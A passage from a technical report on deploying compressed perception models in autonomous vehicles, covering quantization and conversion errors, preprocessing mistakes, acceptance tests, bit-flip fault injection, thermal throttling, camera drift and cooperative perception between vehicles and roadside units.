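To recover an approximate value, the device computes min + q × (max − min) / 255. If the range runs from −6 to 6, one step is 12/255, or about 0.047. Signals of 0.05 and 0.40 are recovered as 0.07 and 0.40, which is close enough. If a single outlier stretches the range to ±60, one step is about 0.47 and both signals are recovered as 0.24, so the difference between them is lost.

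The weights are fixed, so a tool can read their range directly. The range of the signals inside the network depends on the images, so the tool estimates it by running sample images, often a few hundred, through the model, a step called calibration. One odd image in the sample can widen the range, as above. A sample that is too small can make the range too narrow, so the device clips strong signals.

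In *Is INT8 Portable?*, a study from the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, Shin (2026) found that quantizing a transformer-based detector to INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) cut its score on a standard benchmark from 0.42 to 0.24. The score for small objects fell by 77 to 85%. This loss matters for driving because pedestrians look small in the image when they are far away, while the car still has time to stop.

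Shin then quantized only the first part of the network, which extracts features from the image, and the loss was still 37%. A compiler from the chip maker DEEPX quantized slightly more of the same network with no loss. The likely reason is calibration. The first tool set its range by the most extreme values in 100 images, while DEEPX's used a moving average that dampens outliers. Shin reached this explanation by elimination, though the two tools also differed in other ways. DEEPX's compiler left most of the network on the ordinary processor at full precision, so one image took about a second.

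These are all examples of post-training quantization, which needs no further training. The alternative is quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the model trains so that the weights adjust to it. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of each kind in simulation on ten models that match images with text. Post-training quantization generally made the models' confidence scores less accurate, while quantization-aware training improved them slightly.

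They also tested how much the models relied on backgrounds, such as using snow to recognise a wolf. At 8 bits, simple post-training quantization widened the accuracy gap between usual and misleading scenes by 2.6 points, and quantization-aware training widened it by 1.6. With 4-bit weights, the gap widened by 12.5 and 9.1 points respectively.

Quantization-aware training therefore looks better if the team has the data and computing power for it, but it produces a different model. Among the retrained models that beat their originals, those that improved most had internal signals that differed more from the original's. A team that uses this method should treat its earlier tests as evidence about the old model only.

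### Conversion to the device's format

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted five public models with four widely used tools and compared every decision with the original model's, using 7,854 images for the four vision models. All 34 conversions at full 32-bit precision reproduced every decision, but the 8-bit conversions did not. Two compact networks designed for phones lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy, which an accuracy test would catch. Four conversions of the other two vision models stayed within one percentage point of the original accuracy but changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. In one of them, 102 corrected errors nearly offset 114 new ones.

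The choice of calibration images mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Two builds of that same conversion, calibrated on different samples of 256 images, differed on 3.4% of decisions. A recalibrated model therefore needs to be tested as a new model, even if its weights are unchanged.

The same 8-bit model can also give different results on different chips. Shin ran one 8-bit file on several processors, using 1,000 images. Two ARM processors that used the same low-level integer routines agreed on every image, but pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. At full precision, every pair Shin measured agreed completely. Sums of whole numbers are exact on any chip, and the differences arise when the chip scales and rounds those sums back to 8 bits.

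*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) argues the opposite, that 8-bit models give more consistent results across ARM devices. The two findings are compatible, because Shin's perfect match was also between ARM processors. But this consistency doesn't extend to mixed hardware. *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, found that, contrary to expectation, even a very simple 8-bit network gave different outputs on most combinations of Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices.

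Such disagreements cause false alarms when two different computers check each other by comparing results. At 30 images a second, a 4% disagreement rate means more than one false alarm every second. The rate would probably be lower for a detector with ten classes than for Shin's classifier with 1,000, but the comparison still needs some tolerance, which also hides small real faults.

Conversion can also fail completely without warning. When Shin submitted an already quantized model to Qualcomm's tools, the model compiled and ran without error, but the chip did not use the supplied ranges, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's own quantization tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%. DEEPX's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is safer.

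Converting a model from 32-bit to 8-bit does not always make it faster. One 8-bit model ran about twice as fast as its 32-bit version on two ARM processors, but 1.7 times slower on two other processors that lack a suitable instruction. Teams should measure speed on the target device before they accept any loss of accuracy in exchange for speed.

### Rebuilding the image processing

During training, a program resizes each image, puts the colours in a certain order and scales the brightness values. The device needs its own version of that program, often written by other people in another language. Qiu and colleagues introduced typical mistakes one at a time into image classifiers on Android phones:

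| Mistake | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 points |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19 points |
| Brightness on the wrong scale | up to about 20 points |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39 points |

None of these mistakes stops the program. An image on the wrong brightness scale looks washed out, and the model still runs but performs worse. Object detectors were affected less, losing up to 4 points from wrong colours or brightness. Even small differences in image preparation can reduce scores more than quantization does. In one of Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping lowered the score by 1.07 points, about nine times as much as switching to 8-bit numbers did.

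Qiu and colleagues found such bugs by running the same recorded data through the phone and a trusted reference and comparing the output of every layer. A difference at the input suggests a fault in the image processing, and a sudden increase in the difference at a later layer suggests a fault in that layer's code. They traced the zero accuracy of several quantized models to two faulty operations in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones.

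The camera can also affect a model's output. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and had them photograph the same pictures. The same model classified all the photos, and its accuracy was between 59 and 64% for every phone. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, it classified at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly.

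Cidon and colleagues varied one stage at a time to find the cause. Switching between two programs that turn raw sensor data into a picture produced such contradictions for 14% of images, and changing the compression format produced them for almost 10%. Running identical image files on different phones produced them for only 0.6%, and these disappeared when the files used a format that every phone decoded identically. This seems to conflict with Shin's result, but Cidon and colleagues appear to have run an unquantized model, and Shin also found no differences between processors at full precision.

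Cidon and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to respond similarly to two versions of each picture, one from each of two phones. The share of contradictory results fell to 3.9%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary additional training. With only ten photos per class from the second phone, it was 4.2%. A team that changes camera suppliers could therefore do much of the adaptation with a small set of new photos.

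### Why overall accuracy is the wrong test

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, 50 of which show a rare class such as a person in a wheelchair. The original model is right on 95.0% of frames and the deployed model on 94.8%, a difference of 20 frames that most teams would accept. But if all 20 show the rare class, recall for that class (the share of its cases that the model finds) has dropped by 40 percentage points. If the original model found 45 of the 50, the deployed model finds 25.

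Driving data is similarly uneven. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) reports that BDD100K, a large public set of driving images, contains 714,000 cars but only 91,000 pedestrians, 7,000 bicycles and 3,000 motorcycles. A detector could miss every motorcycle with little change in its total number of correct detections.

### Bad weather and unfamiliar scenes

Weather and lighting can reduce a model's performance far more than compression does. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin and Das (2026) trained uncompressed detectors only on clear daytime scenes, and the detectors' performance dropped by up to 63% at night. The important question about compression is whether it adds to such losses.

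*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on artificially degraded images. The table shows three of these sizes. Losses under noise and blur are relative to the same model's score on clean images.

| Size and format | Score on clean images | Loss with light noise | Loss with medium blur | Time per image |
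|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, 32-bit | 40.5 | 24.5% | 13.1% | 3.8 ms |
| Nano, 16-bit | 40.4 | 24.5% | 13.1% | 2.2 ms |
| Nano, 8-bit | 33.3 | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6 ms |
| Medium, 32-bit | 52.3 | 13.3% | 12.3% | 20.5 ms |
| Medium, 16-bit | 52.2 | 13.2% | 12.3% | 6.3 ms |
| Medium, 8-bit | 48.5 | 17.2% | 11.0% | 6.9 ms |
| Extra-large, 32-bit | 55.1 | 11.1% | 11.9% | 61.3 ms |
| Extra-large, 16-bit | 55.1 | 11.2% | 11.9% | 18.2 ms |
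| Extra-large, 8-bit | 52.0 | 12.5% | 15.1% | 18.4 ms |

The 8-bit detectors were more sensitive to noise, which matters at night because dark images are noisy. Blur made little difference except to the largest model. Karimov and colleagues also tried calibrating on a mixture of clean and degraded images, which clearly helped only the largest model.

They describe the 8-bit version as the fastest, but in their measurements the 16-bit version was slightly faster at every size and lost almost no accuracy, so speed was no reason to use 8 bits on that graphics card. Developers have less choice on other chips. On one accelerator that Shin tested, 16-bit numbers were almost 14 times slower.

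In other studies, compression did no consistent harm. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested crowd-counting models on degraded images, using 104 pairings of model and dataset. Reducing precision to 16 bits hardly changed how much the degradation worsened performance. Reducing it to 8 bits lessened the effect in 60 pairings and increased it in 44. Bouguerra and colleagues found an average relative gain of 8.9% in robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather among quantized models that had lost less than 2% on ordinary images. Their explanation is that rounding removes fine detail, so the model relies more on overall shape. The same models did slightly worse on sketches and naturally difficult photos, where fine detail helps.

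The results on noise contradict each other, and several differences between the studies could explain why. Karimov and colleagues ran detectors on a real chip without retraining, whereas Bouguerra and colleagues simulated the quantization of classifiers and retrained many of them. The study by Karimov and colleagues is closer to the case of the car's pedestrian detector.

Evidence is thinner for models that combine vision and language, which some driving systems use to interpret unusual scenes. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), accuracy stayed within about 2 points at 4 bits, but confidence scores became severely unstable at 3 bits. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit versions changed 265 of 9,000 answers, but the scores behind unchanged answers could also shift. A runtime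 monitor that applies a threshold to those scores could therefore behave differently even when the answers stay the same.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blur lowered a 4-bit model's accuracy by 3 points and left its 16-bit version's accuracy unchanged. This is weak evidence that lower precision does harm, because both versions scored 97% on the blurred images. The 4-bit model started at 100% only because the test used images it had already answered correctly.

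### An acceptance test

The team can't predict from these studies how its own model will behave on its chip, so it has to compare the original and deployed models on the same recorded frames. Three comparisons help locate the source of a difference.

| Comparison | Likely source of a difference |
|---|---|
| Original and compressed model, same computer, identical input | Pruning or quantization |
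| Compressed model on that computer and on the target device, identical input | Converter or chip |
| Original pipeline and complete device pipeline, both from raw camera data | Image processing, if the first two agree |

For each frame, the team records whether the original and deployed models were each right. It should count new errors and repaired errors separately, since a repaired error on a parked car does not make up for a newly missed cyclist. The team then splits the counts by class, distance, and conditions such as night and rain. Frames that both models get wrong don't show up as a difference, so the original still has to pass its own tests in each condition.

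The driving task should determine the limits on new errors. When a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the time budget leaves 0.37 seconds for perception, and the on-board model needs 0.28. The remaining 0.09 seconds is less than three frames at 30 frames a second, so a single missed frame may do no harm, but a new gap of three frames uses up the margin. A reasonable rule for the example car would allow no new gaps of that length for pedestrians or cyclists within stopping range, and set a looser limit for objects such as parked cars.

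Such a rule can prove less when groups are small. If the deployed model makes no new errors in n independent cases, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fifty cases show only that the rate is below 6%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. Neighbouring frames of one video are nearly the same case, so the team should count encounters instead of frames. Small samples can also distort measured accuracy. Shin found that a subset of 1,000 ImageNet images overstated accuracy by almost 10 points on average and, for three of the measured effects of quantization, turned a loss into a gain or the reverse.

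A quick check is useful before the full test. Rane picked the 200 images on which the original model came closest to choosing a different answer, and tested whether conversion changed any of those decisions. The check flagged all 40 vision conversions that altered at least 0.5% of decisions, and none of the exact ones. Nearly every 8-bit model would fail such a check, so it can show that behaviour has changed but not whether the change is dangerous. The conversions that kept their accuracy changed mostly close decisions. If a conversion changes many confident decisions, the team should suspect a bug and compare the models layer by layer.

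Comparing outputs on recorded frames also leaves out the effect of the car's own movements, because a wrong output does not change the next recorded image. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that such tests can hide failures that appear once the model is steering. In the robot-control experiments of *DyQ-VLA* (2026), the same small movement error was harmless at one moment and made the task fail at another. The deployed model should therefore also drive in simulation, running on the target chip at its real speed, through the scenes where its outputs differed from the original model's.

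The team has to repeat the test for every chip and camera in the fleet, and whenever the converter or the calibration images change. Each new version of the model needs a similar comparison with the one it replaces.

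## Handling faults, overheating and worn sensors in the device

The acceptance test compares models on a fault-free computer with a clean, well-aimed camera. In service, a bit in the computer's memory can flip, the processor can get too hot to keep up, and the camera can get dirty or move on its mount. These faults may not produce an error message, so the team has to cause each one deliberately and measure what the car does.

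### Bit flips

Radiation, ageing and wear can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If this happens in one of the model's weights, the error affects every image the model processes until the computer reloads the model. An error in a signal inside the neural network usually affects only one image.

The harm depends on which bit flips. The usual 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the fraction. Flipping a single bit of the number 0.5 has these effects:

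| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Quantization limits the damage a flipped bit can do. In an 8-bit model whose signals range from −6 to 6, the worst single flip changes a value by 128 steps, or about 6. The scale factors that convert the steps back into ordinary numbers are usually 32-bit, so a flip in one of them can do more harm.

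Many bit flips have no effect on the output, and engineers call these masked faults. The dangerous flips cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong output without any error message.

### From a flipped bit to the steering wheel

Fault injection means introducing errors on purpose and recording what happens. Ideally a team would start with defects in the circuits, but this can take more than 10,000 days of computing even for a small network. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with flipped bits in the stored weights of YOLOP, a network that finds lane lines, other road users and drivable road surface. The study then follows their effects through to the motion of a simulated car.

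Researchers first flipped the most significant bit of each of the 7.94 million weights in a lane-detection network, one at a time, and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved in a few images. They then took the 1,000 worst flips for each of nine scenarios and simulated a 23-second drive with each flip, letting the faulty network guide the steering. The scenarios combined three road situations (a straight road, a winding road and a vehicle cutting in) with three conditions (daylight, night and rain).

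Between 0.2% and 0.9% of these flips caused a critical failure, in which the car left its lane. This happened twice in daylight, three times at night and nine times in rain. Many more flips disturbed the steering, but the car stayed in its lane. When a vehicle cut in at night, 70% of flips caused steering deviations of more than 1.5 times the fault-free value, but the steering controller usually brought the car back. In a test of ten flips on a real automotive computer, two made the car leave its lane, the same number as in simulation.

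These percentages apply to flips chosen as the worst, so a random flip is much less likely to be critical. But the test could also understate the risk, because the lane-centring car drove at only 12 km/h, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. The most significant bit of a 32-bit floating-point number is also its sign, so the test may have left out the enormous values that exponent flips produce.

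Bit flips in 19 of the network's layers had no effect on the lane estimate. Those layers still need protection in the example car, because some of them mainly serve object detection. The team needs a separate fault-injection test to check whether the car still brakes for the pedestrian.

### Protection against hardware errors

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. For a 64-bit word, seven check bits are enough to identify any single flipped bit, because they can form 128 patterns and there are only 71 positions to tell apart. An eighth bit allows the memory to detect two flips as well. The eight bits take up 12.5% more storage, and using them takes some time and power. They protect weights and signals while they are in memory, but not the circuits that do the calculations.

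Running each calculation twice can detect faults in those circuits, but it takes roughly twice the computing. If the results differ, something is wrong, but the computer can't determine which result is right without repeating the calculation or running a third copy and using the majority result. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, report that meeting safety standards often requires two or three times the hardware. Duplication doesn't detect the error if both copies read the same corrupted weights.

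Limiting the range of the signals inside the network, called activations, takes less computation, at about one comparison per value. The team records the largest values each layer produces in normal driving, and the deployed software lowers anything above these limits to the limit itself. With a limit of 6, it would catch only one of the 32 possible bit flips in the number 0.5, but that flip would turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. The result would still be wrong, at 6 instead of 0.5, but it would no longer swamp every other signal. The team has to include rare scenes when it sets the limits, or the software may cut off legitimate signals.

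The model's weights shouldn't change while the car is driving, so the computer can also regularly calculate a checksum over them and reload the model if the result is wrong. This doesn't protect images processed between a bit flip and the next check.

Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, argue that relying on a single level of the system for protection takes too much power, chip area and time, and recommend spreading protection across hardware, software and application. For the example car, error-correcting memory and range limits are a sensible minimum. The team can then use fault injection to decide which layers are worth calculating twice.

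### Failure rates per hour

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets its strictest requirements for functions at level D. Ranjbar and colleagues give the target for this level as a 10⁻⁸ probability of dangerous failure per hour.

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each run 20 hours a day accumulates 21.9 million operating hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour, the fleet would have about one every four and a half years. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would have about 22 a year.

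Road testing can't show that a computer meets the stricter target. Zero failures in n hours still leave a possible rate of up to 3/n, so the fleet would need 300 million hours without a failure, which would take almost 14 years. Engineers instead multiply estimates for each step. For example, if a computer had one bit flip every 10,000 hours, protection missed one flip in 1,000, and one in ten missed flips was dangerous, the rate of dangerous flips would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. These numbers are only illustrative. Fault injection matters because it supplies the last factor, the share of missed flips that are dangerous.

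The target for the hourly failure rate covers random hardware failures but not performance gaps. The defect behind Waymo's flood recall, for example, would not count toward it.

### Several programs on one computer

A correct output can also come too late. When the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the on-board detector has an average of only 0.09 seconds to spare.

Delays often come from the way programs work together. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, ran three perception models on three separate graphics processors and combined their results. The combined result took far longer than variation in the individual models could explain, because some threads were still processing old images in the queue. Many were 10 to 15 frames old, which is up to half a second at 30 frames a second.

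Liu and colleagues reduced this delay by a factor of more than 2.6 by processing only the images that had changed enough and predicting the objects in the rest. Simply processing fewer images is riskier. At 5 images a second, the system missed many objects when the car was steering sharply or pedestrians were walking nearby, both of which are normal at a junction.

Programs that run on the same chip can also slow each other down. Logging and health monitoring on the main processor can delay a model on the graphics processor, which has to wait for the main processor's instructions. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) moves the control loop onto the graphics processor itself and reports that variation in finishing times fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three networks, but programs still compete for memory. Martín and colleagues found the same limitation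 in a feature that reserves part of a small Nvidia Jetson's graphics processor for each model, because it divides the computing units but not the memory. Some data-centre chips can divide both.

A fixed schedule can add delay too. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production car computer from Sony Honda Mobility that originally waited for all its perception programs at fixed 100 ms intervals. One slightly late program could delay the whole chain by a full interval. The new design labels data with the time the front camera took the image and combines the main results as soon as those with the same label are ready. Less important results can arrive separately, and the software adjusts them for movement since they were measured.

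The new chain takes 296 ms on average from camera shutter to finished plan, against a budget of 350 ms. It depends on the camera and lidar measuring at coordinated times, because otherwise small timing errors build up until a program misses its interval.

### Crowded scenes and the worst case

The amount of computation depends on the scene. Some detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each one, so their computing time varies more than that of detectors that process the image in one pass. Tracking and prediction also take more computation as the number of road users grows. A planner that considers every pair of road users has 45 pairs to check when there are ten road users, but 1,225 when there are fifty. The car may therefore take longest to respond at a crowded junction, where delays are most dangerous.

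Cropping the image to the important regions doesn't always save time. Liu and colleagues found that one common detector, Faster R-CNN, needed unusually many calculations for some small images because it enlarged them first.

Tests can't prove an upper limit on how long a task takes, because a later run may take longer. To prove a limit, engineers need to know how the chip orders competing tasks, but manufacturers of graphics processors disclose little about this. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) explains that the analysis therefore has to make pessimistic assumptions. The paper reduces the calculated worst case by up to 32.8% by fixing more of the order in advance, but calls predictable scheduling of such tasks an open problem.

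To handle late answers, the software should discard old images and set a deadline for each result, as it should for remote answers. It should also reserve processor time for the pedestrian detector. Tests should include the most crowded scenes with every other program running.

### Heat

Processors slow down when they get too hot, which engineers call throttling. In a simple model, a chip that runs at constant power settles at

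temperature = air temperature + R × power

where R describes how poorly the device gets rid of heat. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, assume an R of 2 °C per watt, a maximum power of 25 watts and throttling at 90 °C. At an air temperature of 45 °C the chip would settle at 95 °C, so it can't run at full power for long. Starting from idle, it reaches the limit after about a minute. It can sustain at most (90 − 45)/2 = 22.5 watts. If dust on the heat sink raised R by 20%, that would fall to less than 19 watts.

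In one simulation, a robot that always used its largest detector went up to 12.5 seconds without an on-time result at 45 °C. A car at 50 km/h would travel 174 metres in that time. But the deadline was very tight, and the large detector missed it about half the time even when the chip was cool. With a deadline 25% longer, a program that switched to smaller detectors after a slow answer missed only 0.5% of deadlines, even though the chip was throttling 12% of the time. Spare time and a smaller backup model therefore prevent most of the harm, though the smaller model is somewhat less accurate.

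Roy and colleagues also tested a program that forecasts the chip's temperature five seconds ahead and switches models before throttling starts. A well-chosen temperature threshold worked equally well on a familiar chip. But when R was 20% higher and the air was at 55 °C, a fixed threshold allowed throttling up to 29% of the time, while the forecast prevented it. The forecast used the correct heating values for the hotter chip, so a real device would need to measure them again as it ages.

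Measurements on real hardware vary widely. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, began throttling after 14 to 17 minutes of running a vision-language model and ended up about 24% slower. A ten-minute test would have missed the problem. A Jetson computer in the same study stayed at or below 65 °C. Roy and colleagues cite another test in which a more powerful Jetson in an outdoor enclosure throttled under an artificial full load at 40 °C, but not when running an ordinary detector, which drew half as much power.

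According to *ThermE* (2026), the main and graphics processors of such a Jetson heat up together because they share cooling, so heavy work on one limits how hard the other can run without overheating. Changes in processor speed caused by temperature can also expose software bugs. In *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) simulated temperature swings while testing two widely used programs for running models in cars. They found 18 crashes and 3 cases of invalid numerical output, and linked 11 of these 21 bugs to temperature.

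The heat test should run the complete software at full load until temperatures stop rising. The team should set the chamber to the highest temperature expected inside the enclosure, since a closed signal cabinet in the sun gets much hotter than the air around it. The longest gap between on-time answers is more informative than the average speed.

### Scoring an answer when it arrives

Ordinary detector tests compare the output with the scene at the moment the camera recorded it. By the time the car receives the output, the scene has changed. Streaming perception tests compare each output with the scene at the moment the output becomes available, so a slow detector can score worse than a faster but less accurate one.

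*Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to detectors for event cameras, which report changes in brightness instead of complete images. On driving data, a delay of 33 ms lowered one detector's score from 47.4 to 43.2 out of 100. The score fell by 0.5 points for the slowest-moving third of objects and by 10.1 points for the fastest third. Even perfect bounding boxes would score only 73 after such a delay.

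Training the detector to predict where objects would be 33 ms later raised the score to 46.2, recovering about 71% of the loss, and added less than a millisecond of computing time. A standard method that extends each object's recent motion reached 45.6, so a team can get much of the benefit without retraining.

The example car's perception stage takes 281 ms, more than eight times the delay in this test. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 42 cm in that time, about the width of a body. Predicting that far ahead is harder, and it helps least with someone who has just stepped out from standing still, because there is no earlier motion to extend. Predictions also become inaccurate if the computer throttles, since a prediction made for 33 ms ahead is out of date when the result takes 80 ms. Sen and colleagues used a powerful desktop graphics processor, so the team should repeat the test on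 the car's computer while it is hot and fully loaded.

### Dirty lenses and crooked cameras

Dirt on a lens usually builds up slowly, so the model may detect distant pedestrians later and later without any sudden change that would raise an alarm. Useful signs of dirt include a mark that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, and a drop over days or weeks in the distance at which the system first detects ordinary cars.

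A small change in a camera's alignment can cause a large error in its distance estimates. A camera at height h can estimate the distance to a person's feet as h/tan θ, where θ is the angle of the feet below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a pedestrian 30 metres away, θ is 2.9 degrees. If the camera tilts by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate can become 36 metres. The car would then overestimate its stopping room when it had almost none to spare. Lidar measures distance directly, so a steady difference between the lidar and camera distances can reveal the tilt.

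The computer that Saito and colleagues describe has independent functions for detecting dirt and checking sensor aim. Their findings don't feed into the step that combines perception results, so another part of the system has to act on them, perhaps by washing the lens, giving more weight to radar and lidar, or slowing the car.

To test these responses, teams can put real dirt on a lens, turn a camera by a known angle, or alter recorded images. Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) automated the last approach in *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*. A language model wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults such as fog, raindrops and lens distortion, and an image generator applied them to pictures from a small wheeled robot on an indoor-scale track. The typical error of the robot's lane-following model roughly doubled, from 0.105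 on normal images to 0.209 in the worst fog scenario. These errors are fractions of the model's normalised image scale, not metres on a road.

That figure is probably not a fair measure of fog's effect. Pasandideh and Rettberg also report R², which equals 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true lane positions, and it fell only from 0.85 to 0.755. The two sets of figures together give a variance of about 0.07 for the normal images and 0.18 for the fog images. These should be nearly equal if the fog images showed the same scenes, so the two tests probably used different images or calculated the error differently.

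Even the mildest conditions in the study, such as small raindrops, had errors about 71% above normal, so the image generator may have caused part of the increase by altering the picture in other ways. Running normal images through it without adding a fault would show how much. The study also used still images, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have left its lane, and a comparison with randomly generated faults is still to come. Generated images are useful for finding conditions worth testing, but the team should confirm the important ones with real dirt and water.

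### Roadside units that nobody visits

Staff can clean and check a car's sensors when it returns to a depot, but a roadside camera may go months without a visit, exposed to storms, vibration from lorries and the occasional knock from a maintenance vehicle. Few measurements of how such cameras drift in service have been published, although the effects of drift can be roughly estimated from geometry.

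Suppose a camera 6 metres up reports a cyclist 40 metres away. If the camera has turned sideways by one degree, the reported position is off by 0.7 metres. An upward tilt of one degree that the software doesn't correct for can place the cyclist about 4 metres too close, and the same tilt downwards about 5 metres too far away. Either tilt could make the system place the cyclist in the wrong part of the junction.

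The camera's software can check its aim by comparing the positions of fixed features, such as kerbs, poles and stop lines, with a reference image from the day of installation. With 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view, a one-degree turn shifts these features by about 21 pixels, which is easy to detect when they are visible. Snow, darkness or new road markings can prevent the comparison, so the unit should also record the time of its last successful comparison.

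A dirty roadside camera is especially dangerous if it sends regular messages that the area is clear, because with mud covering its lens it will send them even when cyclists are there. The unit should stop sending these messages whenever its checks of image sharpness and camera aim fail, so that an approaching car slows down as it would after losing the connection.

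## Combining what several vehicles and roadside units see

A lorry parked just before the junction hides a pedestrian from the example car, but the roadside camera sees them walking towards the road. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car, it can't stop in time, because it needs 28.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h. One second earlier the car was 28.9 metres away, so a warning sent then would be just enough if it arrived instantly.

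Cooperative perception finds more road users, at least when the shared data is good. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated a highway on which half the vehicles shared what they saw. A car's own sensors found about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres because other vehicles blocked the view of the rest. Perfect sharing raised the figure to 98%.

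Combining data also helps with real recordings. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded at intersections by one vehicle and one roadside unit. Adding the roadside unit's data raised the average precision for detecting cars from 68.5 to 75.6. Average precision rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it reports false ones.

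### What to send

The sender can transmit raw sensor data, features (the intermediate signals inside its neural network) or a finished list of objects with their positions and speeds. *SGCP* (2026) puts raw data at over 100 Mbit/s per link and object lists typically below 10 Mbit/s. In a comparison in *Sparse2comm* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), features took between 2.6 and 258 Mbit/s, depending on how much the sender left out. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) describes a system whose object lists contain little more than the position, speed and size of about ten objects and take 24 kbit/s on average.

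Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared the accuracy of all three in simulated traffic, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| What the sender shares | Data rate | Score with lidar | Score with cameras | How the receiver can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | over 100 Mbit/s | 0.96 | not tested | Run its own detector on the data |
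| Features | 2.6–258 Mbit/s | 0.87–0.96 | 0.49–0.60 | Only with another model, since the numbers have no plain meaning |
| Object list | under 10 Mbit/s | 0.96 | 0.73 | Compare each object with the map, its own sensors and earlier messages |

Object lists did better here than much of the literature suggests. *SimBEV2X* (2026), for example, ranks feature sharing above both alternatives for accuracy. A good argument for this ranking is that when two cars each see half of a pedestrian, a receiver with both sets of features might combine the halves. With object lists, both detectors may reject their half, and then neither list contains the pedestrian. The lidar test may have been too easy to show this advantage, because nearly every method scored well. The camera test left plenty of room for improvement, but object lists still came out ahead.

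The European and American standards for cooperative perception, ETSI TS 103 324 and SAE J3224, both use object lists. An object list seems the right starting point for the example car, mainly because its software can check each reported object separately. But the list doesn't show what sensor evidence led the sender to report a cyclist. *VeriFuse* (2026) addresses this by requesting a small piece of that evidence only when reports from two senders conflict.

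### Delay and position errors

Each 100 ms of uncorrected delay misplaces a car travelling at 50 km/h by 1.39 metres, but a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s by only 15 cm, so delay matters most for fast vehicles. An error in the software's estimate of the sender's heading shifts objects sideways, and the shift grows with their distance from the sender. If the estimate is wrong by 1°, an object 50 metres away appears 50 × tan 1° = 0.87 metres from its true position. A heading error can therefore easily misplace a pedestrian more than delay does.

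Motion compensation corrects most of the delay. The sender stamps each object with the time of measurement, and the receiver calculates

current position = reported position + speed × age of the measurement

If a car brakes at 6 m/s² for 200 ms, it ends up only ½ × 6 × 0.2² = 0.12 metres from the position predicted by assuming constant speed. At constant speed, it would have moved almost 2.8 metres in that time. After 500 ms of braking, the prediction is off by 0.75 metres.

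Time stamps help only if the clocks agree. A 50 ms difference between two clocks misplaces a car travelling at 50 km/h by 0.7 metres, and the receiver can't detect the error from the message. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports timing errors of 30 to 50 ms between participants in three earlier real datasets, including DAIR-V2X. For their own dataset, they set every clock by satellite signals.

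Pose correction reduces errors in a vehicle's estimated position and heading, which together are called its pose. The software finds objects that both participants see, such as poles and parked cars, then shifts and rotates one participant's data until the objects line up with the other's. It needs several shared objects that are well spread out. Wu and colleagues aligned lidar scans this way, using the moment in each recording when the car's view overlapped most with the roadside unit's. A car on the road also has to align its data when the views overlap less, so its alignment will often be worse than in such a dataset.

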